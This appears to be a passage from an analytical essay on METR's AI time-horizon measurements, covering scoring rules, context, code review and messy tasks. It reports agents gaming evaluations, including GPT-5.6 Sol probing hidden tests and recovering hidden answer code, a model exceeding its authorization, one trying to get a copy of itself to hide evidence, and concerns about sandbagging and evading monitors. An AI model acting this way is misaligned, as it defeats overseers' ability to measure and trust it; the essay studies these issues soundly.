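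The spacing of METR's tasks explains why each new task multiplies the horizon, but not why models keep gaining tasks at a steady pace. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a different one and still got exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores rising at a roughly constant rate, and models doing consistently worse on longer tasks. shash42 came to agree that the choice of curve hardly matters, and guessed that the trend would have broken if accuracy had stalled for months.

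METR mostly adds models that it expects to extend the frontier, and a chart of record holders can't go down, but this selection doesn't guarantee that the records will double at regular intervals.

Kwa defended the scale in the comments. METR built the suite to span a wide range of lengths, but it found from data that success falls along a logistic curve as human time rises. Kwa also considers it natural for time to grow exponentially with complexity, because a task at one level of complexity contains several tasks from the level below. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, draws a more skeptical conclusion from much the same relation, since steady progress through the levels would look exponential in hours. Kwa answers that going from failing easier mathematics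 benchmarks to succeeding at olympiad problems is a dramatic improvement for models on any scale.

Another dispute was whether success fell neatly with task length only because METR had included single-step tasks of under a minute, as shash42 thought. A reader removed those tasks and found that average success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 on the full suite. However, the share of variation that length explained dropped from 83% to 51%. Kwa replied that this always happens when the range of task lengths narrows, and that length would explain nothing on a suite of only 47-minute tasks. That is correct, but the lower figure still means that length is a weaker guide to which of the longer tasks a model can do.

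The argument about an automatic exponential fails, but the argument about topics does not. Kwa agreed that the limited number and distribution of tasks are among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. Another commenter answered that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and several other benchmarks, not on 14 tasks. This reply defends the long-run trend well, but it gives less support to forecasts that use the faster recent trend, because that trend depends largely on the few tasks in the critical range.

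### How METR treats a run that cheated

In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that it was seeing increasingly clear cases of agents cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. Cheating is harder to catch when an agent uses improper information to get an ordinary passing score, so METR has to inspect what the agent did as well as its result.

Each METR evaluation produces more than a thousand runs. According to its page of running estimates, METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR considers it cheating if an agent exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. By default, it marks runs that involve cheating as failures.

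This rule contains an assumption about what the agent would have done honestly. Let a be the share of runs that pass honestly, c the share that cheat, and q the chance that the agent would have solved the task in a cheating run if it had not cheated. Its honest success rate is then

a + qc

METR's rule counts cheating runs as failures. Another option is to drop them, which assumes that the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others. A third is to count them as successes. Suppose that on eight-hour tasks an agent passes honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 30% and fails honestly in the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are dropped and 70% if they count as successes. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, which is a typical slope, the corresponding 50% horizons would be about 5, 11 and 21 hours.

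METR's standard rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, is the most sensible one for forecasting automation, because an employer who wants a working program gains nothing from an agent that only games the test. The rule probably makes the measured horizon somewhat too short, since an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved. Excluding cheating runs probably makes the horizon too long if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck.

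### Horizons under different rules

The scoring rule has made a large difference to the estimates for two OpenAI models from 2026. gentic.news relayed the figures for GPT-5.4 from an observer. METR (2026) published the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol itself in June, with 95% intervals for two of them.

| Model | Cheats count as failures | Cheating runs dropped | Cheats count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
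| GPT-5.4 | about 5.7 h | no figure | about 13 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) | more than 270 h |

For GPT-5.4, the choice changes the horizon by a factor of 2.3, which moves the model from well behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead of it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the factor is at least 24. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it recovered hidden code that described the expected answer.

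METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Its report does not give the rate as a percentage, but dropping the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks that were important to the horizon estimate, so the model must have cheated in every run on those tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a success curve with a horizon of 11.3 hours implies 43% success on 16-hour tasks, while one with a horizon of 270 hours implies 92%. The two largest estimates extrapolate far beyond the suite's longest tasks.

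How cheating runs are scored could determine a forecast. If horizons double every seven months from June 2026, a forecast that starts from GPT-5.6 Sol's strict score reaches a one-month horizon in 27 months. Dropping the cheating runs shortens this to nine months, and if they count as successes, the model's horizon is already longer than one month.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable way to assess the risk, but if METR uses the trend to interpret a model's results, those results can't also serve as independent evidence for the trend.

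The amount of cheating also depends on how evaluators word their instructions, as METR acknowledges. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week attempt to repeat some of METR's findings. Clearer instructions did not reduce cheating, but when the experimenter added an instruction about the situation, the model cheated in only three of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Even so, comparing the rates of flagged cheating between models is fair only if the prompts are the same.

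### Faulty tasks and weak elicitation

Other errors make measured horizons too short. An agent may fail because the instructions are confusing or because the scoring program rejects a correct answer. When METR prepared TH1.1, it removed or redefined about a third of the original tasks. Some of these had been too easy to cheat on, and others had been unfairly hard.

If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible to pass, an agent needs a 56% success rate on the working tasks to reach 50% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this makes its measured 50% horizon 23% too short. To reach 80% overall, it needs 89% on the working tasks, which makes its measured 80% horizon 55% too short. Faulty tasks therefore shorten horizon estimates more at high reliability, and may explain part of the gap between the two horizons.

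Scoring can also penalize an agent for doing what it was told. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in January 2026 researchers documented cases in which agents aimed for a score stated in the instructions and lost credit for it. An auditor who looks only for undeserved passes would miss these cases.

Short horizons may also result from weak elicitation, which means that evaluators fail to get the best performance out of a model, for instance because its tools don't suit it or it runs out of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). METR chooses and adjusts the tools on a small set of development tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. Keeping the development tasks separate from the test tasks also prevents METR from tuning an agent to the tasks that determine its score.

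METR changed its testing software in January 2026, which gives some idea of how much the setup affects measured horizons. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o's and o3's success rates differed by more than chance would explain, and both models did better with the old software. On the new suite, three models had almost the same horizons with either software. These differences are smaller than one doubling, so they would delay or advance a forecast by a few months at most. The comparison doesn't measure how much better a model might do with tools that METR has not tried.

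In its February 2026 progress report, METR noted that models may also deliberately underperform in evaluations, and said it had improved the automated monitors for both this and cheating.

### Do these errors change the doubling time?

As with errors in human times, inflation from cheating and targeting makes the doubling time look too short only if it grows. Let D be the true doubling time and m the time in which the inflation factor doubles. The measured doubling time M is then given by

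1/M = 1/D + 1/m

The measured horizon doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If the true doubling time was seven months, the horizon doubled only five times, and Opus 4.6's true horizon was about two hours. For inflation to explain the whole acceleration, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 would have to be almost six times too high, assuming its GPT-4 estimate was not inflated.

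Without audits, cheating could produce errors this large. METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026 and reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The measured horizon doubled once between the two models under METR's standard rule, but would have doubled more than four times if METR had counted cheats as successes. The audits remove most of this false growth, but cheating that reviewers miss could still steepen the trend if newer models become better at hiding it.

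Cheating does not necessarily increase with each generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are not METR's tasks, and the zero rate may not reflect better behavior. METR warned in June that if future models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of cases in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

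METR keeps most of its tasks private, which provides a check on targeting, and for openly available models it uses only hosting companies that retain no data. When Barry excluded the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Even if inflation caused the entire drop and GPT-4's horizon was accurate, the doubling time between the two models would be 5.2 months instead of 4.7. Memorized answers to public tasks therefore can't explain much of the acceleration. But keeping tasks private doesn't prevent training on similar problems, since anyone can read about the kinds of task in HCAST.

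The new suite is a similar check. If developers had fitted their models to the original tasks, adding new ones should have lowered those models' estimates, but the estimates for recent models rose. This is evidence against narrow training on individual tasks, although METR changed other things at the same time. It is only weak evidence about training on whole topics, because all the added tasks came from HCAST.

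Results on benchmarks outside METR's suite are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. This pattern would be expected if targeting had raised the recent slope, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, too little to rule out acceleration there too.

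Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR also found faster progress on a broader index, with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. An index of many benchmarks is harder to inflate by training on one of them, but developers could still inflate it by concentrating on the kinds of task that benchmarks generally contain.

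Training on a whole field, unlike training on a test, can produce real improvement. If developers teach models to find security flaws and speed up machine learning code, the models become more useful for that work, and a longer horizon correctly reflects that improvement. The error is to apply the same growth rate to fields that developers have not trained for or whose results no program can check. METR has recently been careful about this, calling Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" (METR, 2026). That judgment relied mainly on a new task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

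## Experiments on work inside real software projects

METR's horizons measure tasks by the hours a newcomer would need, whereas an employee may have worked on the same project for months or years. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced staff know that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. For example, a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, may recognize a bug from an earlier one, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. If an employer already has someone with this knowledge, an agent that completes a task that would take a newcomer two hours may save much less than two hours.

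The essay *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR is measuring the wrong thing for predicting the automation of programming jobs. Low-context tasks put people and agents on an equal footing by removing the conditions in which people have an advantage. The essay calls for tasks with as much context as ordinary development work, timed with people who know the project. This is the right comparison for work that insiders do now, but it matters less for work that companies already send to freelancers, who also start as newcomers.

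### Newcomers and maintainers on the same repairs

In a small experiment that Kwa and colleagues ran at METR in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve issues (requests for a repair or an addition) in one of METR's own code repositories. Kwa and colleagues chose five recent issues and split one in two. The models could not have seen the solutions in training. Maintainers recorded how long they took to resolve each issue, and contractors attempted some of the same work, which gave times from both groups for four issues.

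| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weights in a resampling procedure | 20 min | 113 min, not yet mergeable | 6 | 93 min |
| Half of the two-part issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min, small flaws | 19 | 88 min |

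Kwa and colleagues also gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and maintainers scored the results as they would score a colleague's work. The agents succeeded about as often as METR's success curves predict when task length is measured by the contractors' times, and less often than the curves predict when it is measured by the maintainers' times. Adding the comments was the simplest job for a maintainer, but no agent completed it in about 30 attempts.

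On issues like these, an agent's horizon is therefore 5 to 18 times shorter in maintainer hours than in newcomer hours. Measured in maintainer time, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 would fall from 110 minutes to between 6 and 22 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. This factor of 5 to 18 is a benchmark-to-work ratio, meaning an agent's horizon on a benchmark divided by its horizon on everyday work at the same success rate. If the ratio stayed constant, it would delay a one-month horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which is 16 to 29 months at the slow rate of seven months per doubling, or 8 to 15 months at the fast rate of 3.6 months.

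The same ratio probably does not apply to long tasks, however. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on every issue, whether the maintainer needed five minutes or twenty. If newcomers need about 80 extra minutes to find their way around a project, whatever the task's length, o3's horizon in maintainer time would be half an hour, but Opus 4.6's would still be 10 hours 40 minutes, and the delay to the forecast would almost disappear.

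Another check by Kwa and colleagues also suggests that unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks with estimates of under 15 minutes. The geometric mean of those times is about eight times the four minutes that METR assigns to such tasks. Two tasks with estimates of one to four hours took the baseliners between two and three hours.

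Ten timings are too few to settle the question. The longest of METR's own issues took a maintainer almost four hours and would have been the most informative, but there is no contractor time for it. A month-long project might also keep raising questions that only an insider can answer, so the extra time contractors need would grow with the work. Still, critics have little reason, based on the available data, to divide a 12-hour horizon by 18. If the extra time is fixed, horizons in insider hours have grown faster than METR's chart shows, because subtracting a fixed amount shrinks the shortest horizons by the largest proportion. Witkin worries about the opposite, that METR overstates long tasks the most.

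### Working code that reviewers would not accept

METR's scoring programs check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether other people can read, test and extend it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue and passed the original developer's tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

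METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge (accept into the project's main code) without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

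The results also provide a test of the contractor experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in newcomer hours. With a typical slope of 0.6, the success curve predicts the following rates for work that takes an insider 1.3 hours:

| Assumption about newcomers | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| They are as fast as insiders | 44% |
| They need 80 minutes more | 30% |
| They need 5 times as long | 16% |
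| They need 18 times as long | 6% |

The 38% that passed the tests fits the first two rows and is well above the last two. The manual review result of zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, so it fits only the last two rows. Maintainers also did the scoring in the contractor experiment, so much of what looked like missing context there may be the difference between code that works and code that a maintainer will accept. Dividing a horizon by 5 to 18 for context and then shortening it again for stricter review would therefore partly count the same failures twice.

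These two projects have unusually high standards, and METR selected issues with good tests. It also used a basic agent and spent only a few hours on the instructions. A company that needs a script for one afternoon may accept code that these reviewers would have sent back.

### The developers who slowed down

METR took the 18 issues from a randomized trial in which it had found, in early 2025, that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The slowdown surprised METR because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the developers' tasks were about that long. Critics could cite it as direct evidence that rising horizons did not make AI more useful to people who knew their projects.

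METR suggested that the gap between tests and review helps explain the puzzle, but its own estimates of repair time explain only part of it. METR estimated that the agent's changes, including those that failed the tests, would need 42 minutes of further work on average, compared with about 78 minutes for the whole job. If so, a developer would still have saved time unless writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reading its code took more than about 36 minutes per issue. The repair estimates may also be too low, because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's work with a finished human solution, which a developer facing an open issue does not have. METR itself calls the estimates rough and subjective.

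The slowdown no longer applies to current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, cites newer data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR no longer trusts the trial's design to measure the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI, so the true effect is probably larger than the raw data suggest. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less useful measure.

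The follow-up study removes the best-known evidence that AI task horizons had grown without a matching gain in usefulness. It doesn't show that the two grow at the same rate, and developers who work faster with an agent still choose the tasks and correct the results.

### What review does to the horizon

The 2025 comparison had few tasks, one model and reviewers who did not maintain the projects. In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written them. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI.

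The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under review than under the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

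METR also fitted success curves under both standards. The 50% horizons are as follows.

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR describes Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon as roughly seven times longer for work that passes tests than for mergeable work. If that ratio stayed constant, a one-month horizon for mergeable work would come 2.8 doublings after a one-month horizon for work that passes tests, which is about 20 months at the slow doubling rate or 10 months at the fast one.

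The horizon shrinks much more than the success rate because the curve relating success to task length is shallow. At a slope of 0.6, a drop from 50% to 25% success shortens the horizon by a factor of 3.6, and a shallower curve shortens it further. SWE-bench Verified also covers a narrow range of task lengths, which makes these horizons less stable than those from METR's own suite. Strict reviewing probably explains some of the drop too, since reviewers would have accepted only 68% of the work of a model that wrote code exactly as good as the human-written changes.

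GPT-5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests but below it in the maintainers' decisions, because it wrote lower-quality code. Automatic scores can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as overstate their abilities.

Forecasts depend most on whether the gap is growing. In the 15 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled 3.6 times under the tests but only twice under review. These figures would imply doubling times of about four and seven and a half months, but METR warns against relying on them because its 95% interval for the difference runs from 158 months slower under review to 2 months faster. The adjusted success rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under review, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, and was far from significant, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The study is strong evidence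 that models reach a given horizon later under review, but almost no evidence that their horizons grow more slowly.

Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions because developers write them to check one particular change, as OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks. Such rejections were rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one for which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

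### Benchmarks that grade for merging

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a reusable benchmark from maintainers' judgment. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would check in a review. Programs test whether the code works and whether the agent changed more than it needed to. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where good tests should fail. Language models judge qualities such as readability using the maintainers' written criteria.

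Some criteria are blockers, which a change must satisfy before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails one scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. One task requires a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later redirects warnings, the message will be split in two. Most benchmarks' tests would not detect this problem, but the maintainer had made avoiding it a blocker.

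Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its average solution changes 67% more files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score when the benchmark was released in October, at 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The score is a lower bound on the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because changes that clear every blocker can still lose points for style. For Fable 5.2, that share is at least 49% and probably higher. A human contributor would have done no better in some of the remaining failures. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because closer inspection had turned up problems in the original. FrontierCode's standard is thus higher than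 the one these projects apply in practice. Without data on how long the tasks take humans, nobody can convert the scores into horizons.

### Can agents make up for missing context?

Defenders of the extrapolation reply that an agent can read an entire repository in minutes and so acquire much of what an insider knows, but reading speed did not help much in METR's 2025 experiment on its own issues. The models had general knowledge that the contractors often lacked, such as what a particular tool was for, but struggled to work within a large body of code. Those models date from 2024, and a more recent test also suggests difficulty with unfamiliar projects. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 38.8% of ten tasks in private company code, where it had to work out each company's conventions for matters such as billing and taxes. An earlier model, Fable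 5, had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of public projects, according to The Decoder. Ten tasks are very few, and they may be harder than the benchmark's, but the models could not have learned these companies' code in training.

The argument that agents can learn a project by reading may become stronger as task horizons approach a month, the time a new employee typically needs to become useful. If learning a project takes a roughly fixed amount of time, it would be a small part of a month-long task. But an agent still cannot read what nobody has recorded, such as which customer the company is most worried about losing.

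FrontierCode shows the limits of writing the context down as a remedy. Each of the original prompts included the project's written guidelines for tests, formatting and style, yet Opus 4.8 scored only 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set. Cognition did not report results without the guidelines, so they may have helped considerably. Many of the criteria added in version 2.0 concern things that an agent could infer from the instructions and the code, such as whether a bug it has fixed in one place also occurs in similar code nearby. Failures of this kind come from a lack of thoroughness, and longer guidelines would not necessarily prevent them.

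An insider can also supply missing context by commenting on an agent's first attempt. In the merge study, METR didn't let its agents revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. Reviewing an attempt can be quick. In the experiment on METR's own issues, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score an attempt, and for every issue, scoring was faster than doing the work. People already get large changes accepted this way. Epoch AI analyzed 7,524 changes that OpenAI had merged into the public repository for its Codex coding tool, using three AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimate for a contributor's merged changes exceeded 24 hours on a small but growing share of the days they worked. This supports the forecast that insiders will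 become much more productive better than it supports the forecast that agents will replace them.

The most promising reply is that developers can train models to meet review standards. METR noted in 2025 that recent progress relied heavily on automatic scoring, and that the gap between passing tests and passing review might close if language models learned to judge code quality well enough to guide training. Scores on merge standards have since risen quickly. On FrontierCode's hardest tasks, The Decoder reports 29.3% for Fable 5, more than twice Opus 4.8's score. In METR's merge study, most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already in code quality. The gap therefore seems likely to be temporary.

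Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark. Six of the eight models that Cognition compared scored between 44% and 50% on version 1.1 but between 18% and 29% on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost only about ten points each. The harder tasks in version 2.0 may fully explain the declines, but the weaker models' skill at satisfying reviewers evidently did not carry over well to larger changes judged by stricter criteria.

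Training also requires someone to state the standard the work must meet. For FrontierCode, this took maintainers more than 40 hours per task, even though the projects were public and had well-established conventions. Habits such as writing useful tests and reusing existing code are common to most projects, so a model that learns them from public code can use them almost anywhere. A company's private priorities are much harder to turn into training material, particularly when its goals are unclear or feedback is slow.

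## Tests on messy tasks and tasks with slow or unclear feedback

A programmer fixing a bug can run the tests after every change, but a researcher choosing a new topic may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. METR uses "messiness" for the features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, changing conditions, other people and mistakes that nobody can undo. If agents improve at messy work as fast as at tidy benchmark tasks, messiness only delays the forecast by a fixed amount. If they improve more slowly, the delay grows with every doubling of the task horizon.

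### Sixteen features of messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tested this in 2025 by checking the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features. They picked features they expected to make real work harder than their tasks and to affect agents' performance. Two contractors and a researcher marked each feature as present or absent, and a task's messiness score is the number of features present.

| Aspect of the task | Features that add a point |
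|---|---|
| Goal and scoring | It comes from real work and nobody has simplified it; a program alone cannot score it; the instructions leave out some of the scoring; the result must also serve an unstated purpose |
| Feedback | The agent has no ready way to check its answer; it must seek out information; it cannot easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
| Consequences | A resource can run out; the agent cannot easily start over; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
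| Surroundings | Conditions change by themselves; the agent must coordinate with others in real time; an opponent exploits weak play |
| Novelty | The situation is unusual; the agent must modify itself or build its own tools; it must make itself better at a wide range of tasks |

Some tasks have unstated requirements that the agent has to infer. For example, a task might ask for a small language model that reaches a certain accuracy, but a model that takes a minute to produce each word could meet that target and still be useless. In other tasks, cause and effect are hard to separate. If a computer network occasionally slows down for unrelated reasons, an engineer who has just changed something cannot tell whether the change caused the slowdown.

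Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, so Kwa and colleagues compared agents' success rate on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from the task's length. Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about eight percentage points. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain.

On a success curve with a typical slope of 0.6, a drop in the success rate from 50% to 42% corresponds to a horizon shorter by a factor of about 1.5, or roughly half a doubling. One more point of messiness would therefore delay the forecast date by about four months if horizons double every seven months, and by about two months if they double every 3.6 months.

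Kwa and colleagues then divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, and they found no plateau in the messier one. This is the main evidence for treating messiness as a fixed delay. Witkin objects that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That is a fair point about what agents could do at the time, but it does not contradict the finding about growth. Task length also explains part of the low average, since success on the messy tasks of under an hour rose by 40 points and so must have reached at least 40%.

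### How messy the messiest tasks were

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The messier half of the tasks is therefore messy only by benchmark standards, so the similar growth in the two halves is weak evidence about work like research, management or negotiation.

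The eight-point penalty can't stay constant at higher scores, because it would put an agent's success rate on a research paper 47 to 96 percentage points below its rate on an average task of the same length. For most agents, that means a rate of zero or less. If each additional point instead continues to shorten the horizon by half a doubling, the horizon for writing research papers would be 3 to 6 doublings behind the horizon for the suite's average task. That is a delay of about two to four years at the slow rate, or one to two at the fast one. No data support this assumption beyond a score of 8, but the calculation shows that even a very large penalty would only postpone the forecast if both horizons grew at the same rate.

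The score is crude because every feature counts for one point, however much it matters. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, so the penalty may not hold for much older or newer models. Few short tasks were messy, so it is hard to separate the effects of messiness and length.

One small experiment shows that intuitions about messiness can be wrong. An HCAST task requires finding a fact that appears in one of many documents. Kwa and colleagues made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and removing the hint about which report to read. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the ARA report, and guessed. Without the hint,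 it searched more widely.

Records of agents' runs suggest that feedback is the task feature that matters most. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while using queries sparingly. Without a test or a checking script, all the models often had trouble telling whether their solution was correct. Kwa and colleagues sampled 32 failed runs by o1, and in half of them the agent gave up partway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer. Agents were also slow to look for information. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, they usually guessed the commands and read the manual only after getting an error message, which a messy project may not produce.

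### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements in November 2026 with a new task suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The capabilities that METR can verify automatically are still growing exponentially. Across TH1.1 and TH2, horizons doubled every 3.6 months, which is between the rates that TH1.1 alone gives for models released since 2023 and since 2024.

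Adding longer tasks improves horizon estimates most for the strongest models. When METR moved from its original suite to TH1.1, which had about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. TH2 should improve estimates for newer models in the same way, although estimating task lengths adds its own error. If METR's estimates for the new, longer tasks were twice the true lengths and its times for shorter tasks were accurate, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months over a year would mean a true doubling time of 5.1 months. That would still be faster than the long-run trend of seven months.

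The more important limitation is that METR's best-measured trend covers the kind of task that current training methods suit best. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

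METR drew the same distinction when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development despite its progress on verifiable tasks.

### Designing evaluations and grading arguments

The November update also includes tests of judgment relevant to automating AI research. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the designs. The graders know what they need because designing evaluations is METR's own work. A good design should measure something that matters, be hard to cheat on, and not be too easy for the next generation of models. The agent has no program to check whether a change has improved its design.

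Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if "useful" means that a researcher would adopt the design and "borderline" means that the best designs come close enough to make a grader hesitate. On that reading, the headline that no design was useful is accurate but leaves out most of the year's progress, and saying that models can now design evaluations would be just as misleading.

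A standard like this is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people meet it. In METR's merge study, maintainers often rejected even human-written code. If METR's researchers would also reject many of their colleagues' first drafts, a borderline grade is a better result than it sounds.

In the other test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is a sensible choice because no experiment settles whether an argument is good, and a model cannot learn by trial and error during the task. But like every test of this type, this one uses human judgments as the standard, so a model that disagrees with the graders may have worse judgment or merely different views.

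Anthropic faced that problem in building TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic included only pairs on which the researchers agreed, and estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. Models agreed less often. However, the researchers' agreement exceeded chance only after they had discussed and revised their judgments. When experts agree this weakly, a test needs many more than 92 pairs to show whether one generation of models is better than the last.

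The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

### Research with a score after every experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study from the month before METR's update, seems to show the opposite. It compared AI models with human experts at experimental taste, meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts.

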